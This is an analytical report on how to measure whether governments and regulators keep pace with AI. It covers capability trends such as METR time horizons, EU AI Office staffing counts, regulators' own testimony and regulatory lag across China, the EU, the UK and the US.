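# Measuring whether institutions are keeping pace with AI: indicators of governance capacity and their limits

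## What it would mean for institutions to keep pace with AI

Governance capacity is the ability of public institutions to understand AI systems, set rules for them, and get those rules followed. These institutions include regulators, standards bodies, international organisations and public evaluators (government bodies that test AI models). Many people believe this capacity is falling behind the technology. *As AI accelerates, governments are increasingly being left behind* (Satariano and Kang, September 2026) makes this claim in its headline and reports that AI dominated the European Commission's planning for 2027. In *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, published by the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, Lan Xue of Tsinghua University called the difference in speed "probably the greatest challenge" to effective governance.

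The claim may well be true, but it is vague. It compares two speeds, so to test it, we have to say what is changing on each side and how to measure how fast. Nobody can observe governance capacity directly, so people rely on countable indicators of it, such as the size of a regulator's staff or the number of months it takes to pass a law. Capacity here means only the power to act, and a capable institution can still make bad decisions.

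### The pacing problem

Scholars of law and technology use the term "pacing problem" for the claim that "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation," as the law professor Gary Marchant put it in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018). The name comes from Arizona State University, where a centre for applied ethics funded "The Pacing Project" under Marchant and two colleagues. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) brought the idea to a wider readership.

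In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, his own chapter in the 2011 volume, Marchant argued that technology is speeding up while legislatures, agencies and courts are, if anything, slowing down. As evidence of the speedup, he pointed to computing power, DNA sequencing and nanotechnology patents. One of his examples shows that even when a legislature acts, it can write a law too rigid to adapt. The US Congress based its clean air deadlines on a particular ozone standard, but in the same statute it told the Environmental Protection Agency to revise that standard periodically. Once the standard changed, enforcing the deadlines as written would have been absurd.

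According to Marchant, the mismatch leaves some problems under obsolete rules and others without meaningful oversight. These failures would look different in the data. A country with obsolete rules can have many laws and therefore score well on an index that counts them.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a related problem, now called Collingridge's dilemma. A technology is easiest to steer when it is young, but its effects are least known then. By the time the effects are clear, firms and users have built so much around it that changing course is expensive. Andrew Askland, in his introduction to the volume by Marchant and colleagues, calls this entrenchment "lock-in".

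The dilemma matters for measurement because it means that the ideal delay is not zero. Askland considers the objection that the law should wait until a technology is close to use. He answers that lawmakers who follow a technology early will learn it more easily and may influence its design before lock-in. He also grants that reviewing a new technology under conventions it is about to make obsolete could stifle it. His answer supports early attention better than it supports early rules, a distinction that an indicator rewarding whoever legislates first would miss. Some of Marchant's remedies fit that reading, including sunset clauses (which end a law on a set date unless lawmakers renew it) and compulsory periodic reviews, because both make an early mistake easier to undo.

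### Level, rate and lag

"Keeping pace" can mean at least three things. The first is level, or whether institutions have enough capacity for today's AI systems. The second is rate, or whether that capacity is growing as fast as the demands AI places on it. The third is lag, or how late official responses come. People switch between these meanings, often within a paragraph, even though they can lead to different conclusions.

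Take an invented regulator over three years.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials able to test AI models | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Officials the work requires | 40 | 60 | 120 |
| Level: share of the requirement met | 50% | 67% | 50% |
| Rate: yearly growth in officials, against growth in the requirement | – | 100% against 50% | 50% against 100% |
| Lag: months from a new capability to the first official response | 18 | 12 | 8 |

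The table can be used to argue either that this regulator is keeping pace or that it isn't. Its director could accurately tell a parliament that staff had tripled and that the response time had more than halved. A critic could reply, just as accurately, that the regulator covers no more of its work than it did at the start, and that it lost ground in the last year.

Rate determines whether the level rises or falls. If *K* is capacity and *R* is the capacity that the work requires, the level is *K/R*, which rises only while *K* grows by a larger percentage than *R*. A regulator with enough capacity today can therefore have too little later. Lag is separate because it depends heavily on legal powers. A small agency that already has the authority to act may do so in weeks, much sooner than a large one that has to wait years for a statute.

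Measuring regulatory lag also requires deciding which official response marks its end. This could be a minister's speech, a consultation, a binding rule or a first fine, and the choice can change the measured lag by years.

The most important row in the table is the number of officials the work requires. The figures in that row (40, 60 and 120) are invented, but somebody would have to justify the figures used for a real regulator.

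### From budgets to harms

Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, has studied what to measure when assessing regulators in general. *Defining and Assessing Regulatory Excellence* (Coglianese 2015) separates what a regulator is (well-funded, knowledgeable, honest) from what it does (writing rules, inspecting, fining) and from what happens in the world as a result. These correspond roughly to input, output and outcome indicators.

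In a longer report of the same year, the Penn Program on Regulation's *Listening · Learning · Leading*, Coglianese presented the connections as a chain. A regulator's organisation shapes its actions, which are supposed to change the behaviour of the companies it regulates and so produce outcomes. These outcomes can be substantive, such as less pollution, or perceptual, such as public trust. In the case of AI, a government might fund a public evaluator, which is an input. The evaluator tests a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time) and finds a weakness, which is an output. The company changes its behaviour by repairing the weakness, and the outcome is that fewer people suffer fraud or a cyberattack.

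The chain can break at any link. The company may ignore the finding, or it may comply perfectly with a rule that misses the problem. Coglianese illustrates the second failure with identity checks at airports. False documents are easy to get, so the checks may do little for safety, but they still make passengers feel safer. The policy would therefore look successful in a survey of public confidence.

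Outcomes are the best evidence of whether institutions are keeping pace with AI. People value staff and inspections because they expect them to reduce harm, and only measuring harm can show whether they do.

Outcomes are also the hardest evidence to get. *Performance measurement by regulators* (2016), a guide from the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, explains that a regulator's intended outcomes depend mostly on the organisations it regulates, and also on outside factors. A regulator might do excellent work and still see a careless company cause a disaster, or do nothing for a decade and see no disaster through luck.

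If harm falls, the regulator may not be the cause. Coglianese notes that specialists disagree about whether regulators must show that it is, and Malcolm Sparrow has written that agencies should not feel obliged to prove causality. Sparrow's rule is reasonable for a busy agency with a problem to solve, but it doesn't suit a test of the pacing problem, which is a claim about what institutions contribute.

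Inconsistent records also make measurement difficult. In 2012 Alberta's energy regulator commissioned a review to compare its pipeline safety with that of other jurisdictions. According to the Penn Program on Regulation, the reviewers gave up because each jurisdiction had its own rules about which leaks companies had to report. An "AI incident" is much harder to define than a pipeline leak, which is a physical event involving an old technology.

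Frontier AI adds a further difficulty because the harms that worry people most are rare and very large. A year without a catastrophe could be the result of good governance, luck, or models that cannot yet cause one.

So most evidence about governance capacity comes from steps that precede outcomes, and that evidence has some value. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, unannounced inspections by the responsible US agency, the Minerals Management Service, had fallen sharply. The agency had not analysed important safety data for a decade. Investigators assembled this picture afterwards, and hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were, but the inspection count was available before the explosion. Coglianese says that outcomes are what ultimately matters, but he also recommends measures closely connected to the regulator, which other people's actions cannot distort. Those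 are usually measures of the regulator's own conduct.

Construct validity is the degree to which an indicator measures what it is said to measure. For example, the written theory test for a driving licence can be marked without error and is a good measure of whether a candidate knows the rules of the road. But it is a poor measure of driving ability, because a candidate can get every answer right without ever having driven. Similarly, a count of AI officials may be exact but provide almost no information about whether any of them can find a dangerous flaw in a model.

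### The speed of the technology

The best-known indicator of progress in AI itself is the time horizon, developed by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models. METR estimates how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has a model attempt the same tasks. Models succeed less often on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to that decline, and the time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour time horizon has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. The figure does not mean that the model runs for two hours, or that it could replace somebody for two hours of any job.

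In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the time horizon at 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and at 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The doubling time depends on where the trend line starts. It is 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days from 2023, and 89 days from 2024. At 196 days per doubling, the time horizon grows three- to fourfold in a year, compared with about sevenfold at 131 days and about seventeenfold at 89 days.

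Later estimates fall near the middle. The UK AI Security Institute gave 4.2 months in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), using a stricter version of the measure that requires 80% success. Anthropic gave roughly four months in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). The most recent values in the series are the least reliable. METR cut some of them by up to 20% in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026). In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

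Epoch AI, a research organisation, measures capability differently. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models, into one scale. Epoch AI's undated *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts GPT-4 at 125.8 and GPT-5 at 150, and its *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) puts OpenAI's current flagship at 167. In a separate data insight that month, Epoch reported that the best score had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The zero of the scale and the size of a point are conventions, so the index has no meaningful doubling time.

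Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the time horizon grew about 61-fold and the index rose by about 24 points. A regulator that tripled its staff over the same period would seem to have fallen far behind the time horizon. Its growth can't be compared with the rise in the index, because tripling is a ratio and 24 points is a difference between two scores.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models under human direction, advises watching several imperfect signals at once, including time horizons. It warns that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning the top models score too close to the maximum for the test to tell them apart. Watching several signals is sound advice for tracking AI, but it does not supply a unit for measuring whether institutions are keeping pace.

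One valid comparison is between lag and doubling time, because both are lengths of time. The invented regulator described earlier cut its lag from 18 months to 8. If capability doubled every 196 days in the first year and every 89 days in the third, the regulator's response came about 2.8 doublings late at the start and about 2.7 doublings late at the end. Its lag fell by more than half in months but barely changed relative to the pace of the technology.

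Level and rate are harder to compare because the units differ. One cannot subtract 60 officials from 214 minutes. Comparing percentage growth removes the units but assumes that the need for officials rises in proportion to task length, and there is no particular reason to believe that. If cars became twice as fast, for example, they might call for better cameras and a new speed limit rather than twice as many traffic police.

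Institutions are hard to compare even with one another. Global Competition Review, a trade journal, rates competition authorities around the world each year. Its staff collect data on budgets, headcounts, and cases opened and closed. According to the Penn Program on Regulation, they acknowledge that these figures do not by themselves produce a score, so they combine them with interviews and impressions to award up to five stars.

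The gap between AI and its governance cannot be measured until someone states how much governance capacity a given level of AI capability requires. The invented table assumed this requirement as *R*.

### How much would be enough

Banking shows what such a statement can look like. One aim of the Basel accords, which are agreements among banking supervisors from the major economies, is that a bank should be able to absorb heavy losses without failing. The supervisors turned that aim into a ratio of a bank's capital, roughly the money that its owners rather than its lenders stand to lose, to its assets, with riskier assets counting for more. The basic minimum is 8%, so a bank with €100 billion of risk-weighted assets needs at least €8 billion of capital. An auditor can check the figure, and a supervisor can step in when a bank falls short. The 8% was negotiated by officials, and meeting it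 doesn't guarantee safety, since some banks that did so still got into deep trouble in 2008. But the ratio gives people a shared standard for judging whether a bank has enough capital under the rules.

AI governance has no agreed definition of adequacy, and so no agreed minimum. A minimum could be set for indicators such as the share of frontier models that a public evaluator tests before release, or the number of days between a serious incident and an official inquiry. Choosing it would raise the questions that Coglianese groups under "grading". One is whether evaluators should hold regulators to an absolute standard or grade them on a curve. A curve is easier because it needs only a ranking, but a regulator can rank first in a mediocre field. The significance of an improvement also depends on the problem. In the Penn Program on Regulation's report, Coglianese observes that a ten percent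 reduction would hardly count as high performance on a well-understood problem such as lead in petrol, but could be a real achievement on a stubborn one such as car accidents. People who disagree about which kind of problem AI resembles will interpret the same indicator in opposite ways.

Coglianese asks whether the answers that count should come from the regulator, the legislature that oversees it, or the public. Each has an interest in the result. A regulator that wants a larger budget has reason to set the requirement high, while the legislature may set it low to avoid spending more.

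## Counting regulators' staff and money, and asking regulators themselves

Staff and money are the easiest parts of governance capacity to count, because public bodies have to account for both. Even these input indicators can be unreliable, as in the case of the European Union's AI Office.

### How many people work at the AI Office

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and include the models behind chatbots. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to investigate and fine the companies that make these models. Journalists covering the change published half a dozen different figures for the size of the office's staff.

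*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) gives the most detailed breakdown, which came from a Commission official. In late July the office had 145 staff in six teams, including 38 in the AI safety unit, which oversees the most capable models, and 34 in the regulation and compliance unit.

Most of the smaller staff figures in the press describe the safety unit. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported 36 people two days before Soares. Two days after Soares, tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article that draws on Politico, reported 37. In late September Satariano and Kang reported about 40, a figure that Uuk (2026) relayed in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Rounding and a few arrivals or departures would explain these differences.

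An older figure is harder to reconcile with the others. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had already told a member of the European Parliament (MEP) before the summer that the safety unit had over 40 people. Either the unit shrank as its new powers approached, or she counted differently, for example by including people on loan from national governments.

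The "additional" 38 people caused more confusion. On 31 July the Associated Press reported that the EU was expanding the office by 38 people, who would begin monitoring AI companies. The headline of Fortune's version, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (McNeil, 2026), presented the 38 as a new team. According to Soares, the Commission had only proposed the 38 extra staff, and the posts still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. The safety unit also had 38 people at the time, which may explain the mix-up. Anyone who took the wire story literally could have credited the office with 183 staff instead of the 145 it had.

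News reports also repeat old staff counts. In October 2026, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, an article by the news agency AFP in The New Indian Express, put the whole office at around 125 people. That figure is probably a year out of date, because Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gave "more than 125" in autumn 2025. If it were current, the office would have lost 20 people in its first two months of enforcement.

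When the stale and duplicated figures are excluded, the office appears to be growing slowly. It went from 125 to 145 staff in roughly ten months, an increase of 16%. That meets its founders' plan for more than 140, as reported in Soulier Avocats' *European Commission establishes AI Office to strengthen EU leadership*. But in autumn 2025 the office also told Transformer that it would recruit another 35 people by the end of that year, which would have brought it to about 160. The following July it was still about 15 short.

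The Brussels count leaves out other people who help enforce the same law. National authorities enforce most of the rules on AI systems, while the Commission handles general-purpose models (European Parliament's Members' Research Service, 2026). Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that a scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the office and the national authorities. A panel member who gives the office a few days a month is not counted in the 145, but could be the person who best understands a particular risk.

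### The request for 160

None of these figures shows whether the office has enough people, because that depends on how many the work requires. Campaigners have estimated that number. AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a short Czech article, reports that eight think tanks and dozens of experts asked the Commission in an open letter to reach 160 staff by 2030.

The attribution is doubtful. Soares quotes a letter from SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk, and other organisations that urges the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia whose director signed what appears to be the same letter, also describes it as a call to use the powers in full. Neither account of the letter mentions a number of staff. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) traces the figure of 160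 to a report by another think tank, Pour Demain. That report found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate for the enforcement work ahead and recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. The letter may have borrowed the figure, or the Czech article may have merged the two documents.

Chloé Touzet, SaferAI's policy lead, told Soares that she expects the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years. By her count, only about 35 people work on enforcement, so she wants them to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. If a few companies account for most of the danger, 35 well-chosen people might achieve a good deal before the other 125 are hired.

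The 160 is also easy to misread. The safety unit's 38 people are 24% of it, and adding the 34 in regulation and compliance, who also work on enforcement, brings the share to 45%. Counting all 145 people in the office gives 91%, but that overstates progress because many of them work on other things, such as international coordination. The office had also hoped to reach a total of 160 staff by the end of 2025, so the two figures are easy to confuse.

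Others have asked for more staff. Transformer reports that Axel Voss, a German MEP, wanted at least 200 people in the safety and compliance units alone, and the two units currently have 36% of that. Such numbers are based on comparisons with other teams. An MEP's article in European Business Review cites Virkkunen's promise of 200 staff to enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The size of a comparable team is a reasonable starting point when nothing better exists, but it would be more convincing to add up the hours the tasks require, using figures such as the number of models to evaluate each year and the weeks each evaluation takes.

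The office's tasks are growing too. Christoph describes how a package of amendments to the AI Act gives the office sole supervision of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms. MLex's *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reports a plan to hire 53 people to centralise enforcement and run a sandbox, a supervised setting in which companies can try out new systems. Whether the final number is 38 or 53, some of the new staff will be doing new work, so the office could grow by a quarter and still have no more time for frontier models.

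### The British and American evaluators

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is larger. According to Transformer, it had about 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. AISI now claims over 100 technical staff in an appeal to job applicants on its website. These figures are too imprecise to calculate a growth rate from, and employers have reason to appear large when recruiting. Still, the figures suggest that the institute has kept its technical staff and probably added to them.

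AISI also started with more money. Transformer, citing the think tank Center for Future Generations, reports initial funding of £100 million (about $135 million) for AISI and €46.5 million (about $55 million) for the AI Office. These are starting sums rather than annual budgets, so they don't show what either body spends in 2026.

The best-known budget figure for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is older still. In 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million for the US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration renamed CAISI in June 2025. That figure is a poor guide to CAISI's current resources. CAISI is part of a much larger agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and can draw on colleagues there who would not appear in a count of its own staff.

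### What a headcount leaves out

A headcount counts every person equally, though some matter far more than others. tportal reports that the AI Office's safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, and that the director of the whole office filled in. Transformer found that the office still had no lead scientific adviser in autumn 2025, although applications had closed the previous December. The office had filled both posts by August 2026, but in a headcount this looks the same as hiring two assistants.

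Skill is hard to judge from outside. Virkkunen said that most of the safety unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Cybersecurity expertise helps in judging whether a model can break into a computer network, but much less in judging whether it can help someone make a biological weapon. According to tportal, the unit's new head, Matthieu Delescluse, is a long-serving EU official with a doctorate in neuroscience and no direct experience in AI safety. Simon Möller, who leads on AI safety, came from Google. Wout Schellaert, who had done safety evaluations for OpenAI as an outside contractor, joined the Commission in early 2025 and has since left. Losing one person from a team of 37 reduces the headcount by less than 3%, but it may remove a much larger share of the staff who have ever tested a frontier model.

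Pay is part of the reason the AI Office struggles to hire. Transformer found AI Office jobs advertised at between $55,000 and $120,000, with very low tax, while leading AI companies can offer technical staff packages worth more than a million dollars a year. The Commission's pay scales are rigid and its hiring takes months, so some applicants accept other jobs while they wait. It can also hire only EU citizens and is under pressure to balance nationalities. AISI pays above normal civil service rates and can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical posts.

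At least two people moved from the AI Office to AISI in 2025. The moves count as losses in the AI Office's figures and gains in AISI's, but they did not change the number of people in European public bodies who understand frontier models. Anyone adding up several institutions' headcounts over time should check how many of each institution's recruits came from the others.

Legal powers don't appear in a headcount either. Until 2 August 2026, the AI Office's safety unit could only ask companies to cooperate. From that date, the same people could demand documents, get access to a model for evaluation and order a company to withdraw it from the European market. Christoph gives the maximum fine as 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office used its new powers to send its first formal requests for information before the end of the month. AISI has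 more technical staff than the AI Office's safety unit has staff of any kind, but no equivalent British law to enforce. It is hard to say which has more governance capacity, because AISI is probably better at understanding AI systems and the AI Office is better placed to get rules followed.

### One ratio and several denominators

A headcount is more informative when divided by the workload. One such measure is the number of safety-unit officials per company that makes frontier models. The count of officials, 38, is fairly reliable, but we also need a list of the companies.

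The companies that the unit will oversee include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, according to tportal. Meta, Mistral and xAI are plausible additions. A broader list would include every company that has signed the Commission's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can use to show that they comply with the Act. Transformer counted 27 signatories in September 2025. An even broader list would include the companies that the office has contacted. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that in August 2026 the office wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

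| Companies in the denominator | Number | Safety-unit staff (38) per company | All AI Office staff (145) per company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those named by tportal | 5 | 7.6 | 29 |
| The same five plus Meta, Mistral and xAI | 8 | 4.8 | 18.1 |
| Signatories of the code, September 2025 | 27 | 1.4 | 5.4 |
| Recipients of the training-data requests | more than 30 | under 1.3 | under 4.9 |

The highest ratio in the table is more than twenty times the lowest, although all of them use real numbers. A Commission spokesman could say that the office has 29 people for each leading AI company, while a critic could say that it has barely one.

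The critic's figure is a little unfair, because the safety unit mainly deals with what the AI Act calls systemic risks, such as large cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. The rules on those risks cover only the most capable models, and many of the companies in the lower rows don't make one. The spokesman's figure is worse, because it counts people who have nothing to do with frontier models. Five to eight officials per company is the most defensible range for the safety unit.

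Even that depends on measuring the workload by the number of companies. If the eight companies each released four important models a year, the unit would have 32 models to examine, with about 1.2 officials per model. Four is an assumption, but more frequent releases would add work without adding companies, so the number of officials per company would look stable while the officials fell behind.

The ratio also doesn't measure what five officials could do against a company with thousands of employees. Five may be plenty to check tests that the company runs itself, but would be far too few to repeat those tests.

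### What regulators say about themselves

Another way to find out whether regulators have enough staff and money is to ask them. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights did so on 4 February 2026, as Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* reported. The UK has no dedicated AI regulator, but at least 13 existing regulators deal with AI in their own fields. Three of them gave evidence: the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, and Ofcom, which regulates communications and online safety.

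Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the EHRC, called resources the greatest hurdle. The EHRC's budget has stood at £17.1 million since 2012, when that was the minimum it needed to carry out its legal duties. She said the freeze amounts to a 35% cut in real terms. The regulators told the committee that the Equality Act already covers most discrimination by AI, but they lacked the capacity to enforce it, so they often act only after something has gone wrong.

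Anyone can check the £17.1 million figure in this testimony against the EHRC's accounts. That budget covers all of the EHRC's work on equality and human rights law, of which AI is a small part, so it doesn't show how much the EHRC spends on AI. It does show that a regulator with a new and difficult area of work has had no extra money for it. The claim that money is the *greatest* hurdle is a judgment by someone who would receive the money.

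Regulators have obvious reasons to overstate a shortage. They compete with other public bodies for funds, and a small budget is an acceptable excuse for past failures. The witnesses at this hearing may have had another reason. The committee was interested in creating a dedicated AI regulator, but they preferred a body to coordinate the existing ones. The obvious remedy for a lack of money is to fund the existing regulators, whereas Parliament might respond to a problem with how they are organised by moving some of their work elsewhere.

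Regulators also have reasons to understate their shortages. If a regulator admits that it cannot inspect companies, those companies learn that they are unlikely to be caught. Its head may owe the job to the minister who set the budget. Good people are also harder to recruit to a body that sounds overwhelmed. In the AFP article, the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, called the EU's rules "fully fit for purpose", while Brando Benifei, an MEP who led negotiations on the AI Act, said that the office's staffing was nowhere near enough. Regnier was talking about the rules rather than the staff, but his answer gave little indication that the Commission had just asked for 38 more people.

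One way to deal with this is to give more weight to admissions that hurt the speaker. In the same article, an EU official who asked not to be named conceded that Europe, after waiting months to test Anthropic's Mythos, could again have trouble getting access to the newest models. The official gained nothing by saying so. Andrew Breeze of Ofcom told the British committee that regulation could not keep pace with AI. His statement is harder to classify because it concedes a weakness but also lowers expectations of his own organisation.

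Outside groups have their own aims, but they can offer a check on what regulators say about themselves. According to Digital Watch's *Civil rights groups warn of UK data protection enforcement gaps*, more than 70 organisations and experts asked MPs to investigate a collapse in enforcement by the ICO, saying that its investigations, fines and prosecutions had fallen while breaches rose. The cause could be a lack of money or a reluctance to use the powers the ICO already has. More funding would fix only the first, and testimony about budgets doesn't help to distinguish between them.

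Surveys reach more regulators than a parliamentary hearing can. A survey in 2026 reportedly found that about one in five financial regulators had adopted AI and that 24% collected data on its use by the firms they supervise. The second figure is more informative, because a regulator that collects no such data cannot know how much of its work involves AI, and so cannot say how many people it needs. The answer is also easy to verify, since a regulator that collects data can produce the form it sends to firms. The first figure is harder to interpret, because "adopted AI" could mean anything from a few officials using a chatbot to a system that scans every transaction report.

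Percentages like these usually count each regulator once, so a small island's regulator has the same weight as the one that supervises Wall Street. They also cover only the regulators that replied, so if those already working on AI were more likely to answer, the true shares are lower.

### Whether more staff improves results

People who argue for hiring more staff assume that it leads to better regulation. At the British hearing, the Labour peer Shami Chakrabarti compared AI to medicines, which no developed country would leave without a specialist regulator. Some of the best evidence on what extra staff can do comes from the regulation of medicines.

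In 1992 the US Congress allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to charge drug companies fees and spend them on more reviewers. In return, the agency accepted deadlines for its decisions. Reviews of new drugs had typically taken around two years or more, and by the end of the decade they took about one. *Approval Times for New Drugs* (2003), by Daniel Carpenter and colleagues, linked the faster reviews to the number of staff and found that it made little difference whether fees or taxes paid for the staff.

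The effect on safety is less clear. Ernst Berndt and colleagues, in *Industry Funding of the FDA* (2005), found no statistically significant change in the share of drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. But withdrawals are rare, so a modest increase would be easy to miss. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline had more safety problems later than drugs it approved at other times. FDA officials disputed some of the data, and the researchers issued corrections but stood by their main finding.

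If they are right, the staff made reviews faster, but the deadlines made some reviews worse. Both came from the same law, so somebody who counted only the reviewers would have seen a steady improvement.

The evidence from workplace safety is cleaner, because California's regulator randomly chose some of the workplaces it inspected. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries* (2012), David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared these with similar workplaces that the regulator could have picked but didn't. Injuries fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%, with no sign of job losses. This is evidence that inspections reduce harm and that inspectors are therefore worth paying for. It doesn't show that hiring more people to write guidance would bring the same benefit.

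A drug company cannot sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, so applications form a queue, and extra reviewers shorten it. By contrast, the three British regulators told the committee that they have no power to approve or refuse new AI products in advance. The AI Office can order a company to withdraw a model, but it doesn't license models before release. These AI regulators have no queue of applications, so waiting times can't be used to measure the effect of adding staff.

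The AI Office's closest equivalent to a workplace inspection is its power to evaluate a model. In principle, researchers could study these evaluations as Levine and colleagues studied workplace inspections in California, but they would need enough companies for random selection to be informative and a count of harms that varied from year to year. California has many thousands of workplaces and regular injuries to count, whereas the AI Office's safety unit has perhaps eight companies to watch, and the harms it exists to prevent have mostly not happened yet.

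## Timing how long laws and technical standards take

Regulatory lag is the delay between a new AI capability and an official response. It is easier to check than a regulator's testimony about its own budget, because companies announce models and governments publish laws on known dates. However, it is hard to choose which dates should mark the start and end of the delay.

### Three dates for each capability

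Few people have tried to measure regulatory lag across several countries. One researcher, who published results online in 2026, looked for three dates for each capability: the date its developers announced it (T0), the date a government first formally recognised it (T1), and the date of the first binding rule that covers it (T2). The recognition lag is T1 − T0, the response lag is T2 − T1, and the total lag is T2 − T0.

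The study covers six milestones in language models, self-driving vehicles and protein prediction. The researcher dated each one in China, the EU, the UK and the US, for a total of 24 cases. Data collection stopped at the end of 2025.

China's median total lag was 10.2 months. The EU's was between 32.1 and 62.2 months. The US and the UK had no median because too many of their cases still had no binding rule.

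The researcher also calculates a second set of medians after combining the milestones into fewer groups. China's median triples to 31 months. The EU's median, which was at most about 62 months under the first grouping, becomes at least 62 months.

Grouping AI systems differently can change the measured delay because it changes where the count begins. If GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 count as three capabilities, each has its own starting date, but if they count as one, the delay runs from GPT-3, the earliest. The EU AI Act's duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, 32.1 months after ChatGPT's release and 62.2 months after the paper that introduced GPT-3.

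China's figures show a similar effect. Its lag was 8.5 months for ChatGPT and 5.0 months for GPT-4. Both counts end on 15 August 2023, when China's interim rules on generative AI took effect, and the second is shorter because OpenAI released GPT-4 three and a half months after ChatGPT. The researcher warns that the apparent speedup for later milestones is probably an artefact of this kind.

A recognition lag can be negative. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT was released, and the researcher treats this as early recognition. That is generous, because the Parliament and the Council added the chapter on general-purpose models after the proposal, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026.

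One person chose the milestones and decided which documents counted as recognition or as a binding rule, and the study has not been peer reviewed. Each jurisdiction has only six milestones, so changing one decision could move a median by months or years. The ranking is more reliable than the numbers because China was fastest on every milestone that had reached a binding rule. Part of the explanation is that the study stops counting once there is a binding rule, however narrow, and China writes narrow rules for one kind of AI at a time, whereas the EU wrote a single law for everything from chatbots to lifts.

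### Cases that are still open

Some of the study's 24 cases had not ended by its cutoff date. Statisticians call this right-censoring. It is common in medical trials. When a patient is still alive at the end of a trial, researchers know that the patient survived for at least, say, five years, but not how much longer the patient will live.

For example, Google DeepMind announced the results of AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, in November 2020. By the end of 2025, none of the four jurisdictions had a binding rule aimed at AI of this kind, so the lag was at least 61 months in all four. Recording it as exactly 61 months or leaving it out would make governments look faster than they are.

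Suppose a country has five cases. Three ended after 8, 10 and 12 months, and two are still open after 40 and 60. Leaving out the open cases gives a median of 10 months. Including them gives 12, because both have already lasted longer than that. If the third case were instead still open after 30 months, the middle case would be unfinished, and we would know only that the median is at least 30 months. The study could not establish a median for the US or the UK.

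The waits in those cases have kept getting longer. In September 2026, Mondaq reported that the British government had still not published a consultation on an AI bill and that federal AI regulation remained unlikely in the US.

### Which response ends the count

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and each step of the EU's response also has a precise date. The lag still ranges from 4 to 44 months, depending on which step counts as the response.

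| Official response | Date | Months after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Italy's data protection authority orders a halt to ChatGPT | March 2023 | 4 |
| Political agreement on the AI Act | December 2023 | 12 |
| AI Act enters into force | August 2024 | 20 |
| Duties on general-purpose models begin | August 2025 | 32 |
| Commission gains power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | 44 |

The Italian authority moved quickly because it used existing data protection law, but it could only act on problems which that law covers.

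The other dates all belong to one law. By December 2023, companies knew roughly what it would require and could begin to prepare. They had a legal duty to comply from August 2025, so the first binding rule took 32 months. But governance capacity includes getting rules followed, and the best endpoint for measuring that is August 2026, at 44 months. National authorities gained enforcement powers too that month, according to The Brussels Times' *EU sets timeline for AI transparency rules as deepfake scrutiny escalates*. Some companies had changed their conduct earlier, for example by signing the code of practice, so 44 months overstates the wait for the first effect.

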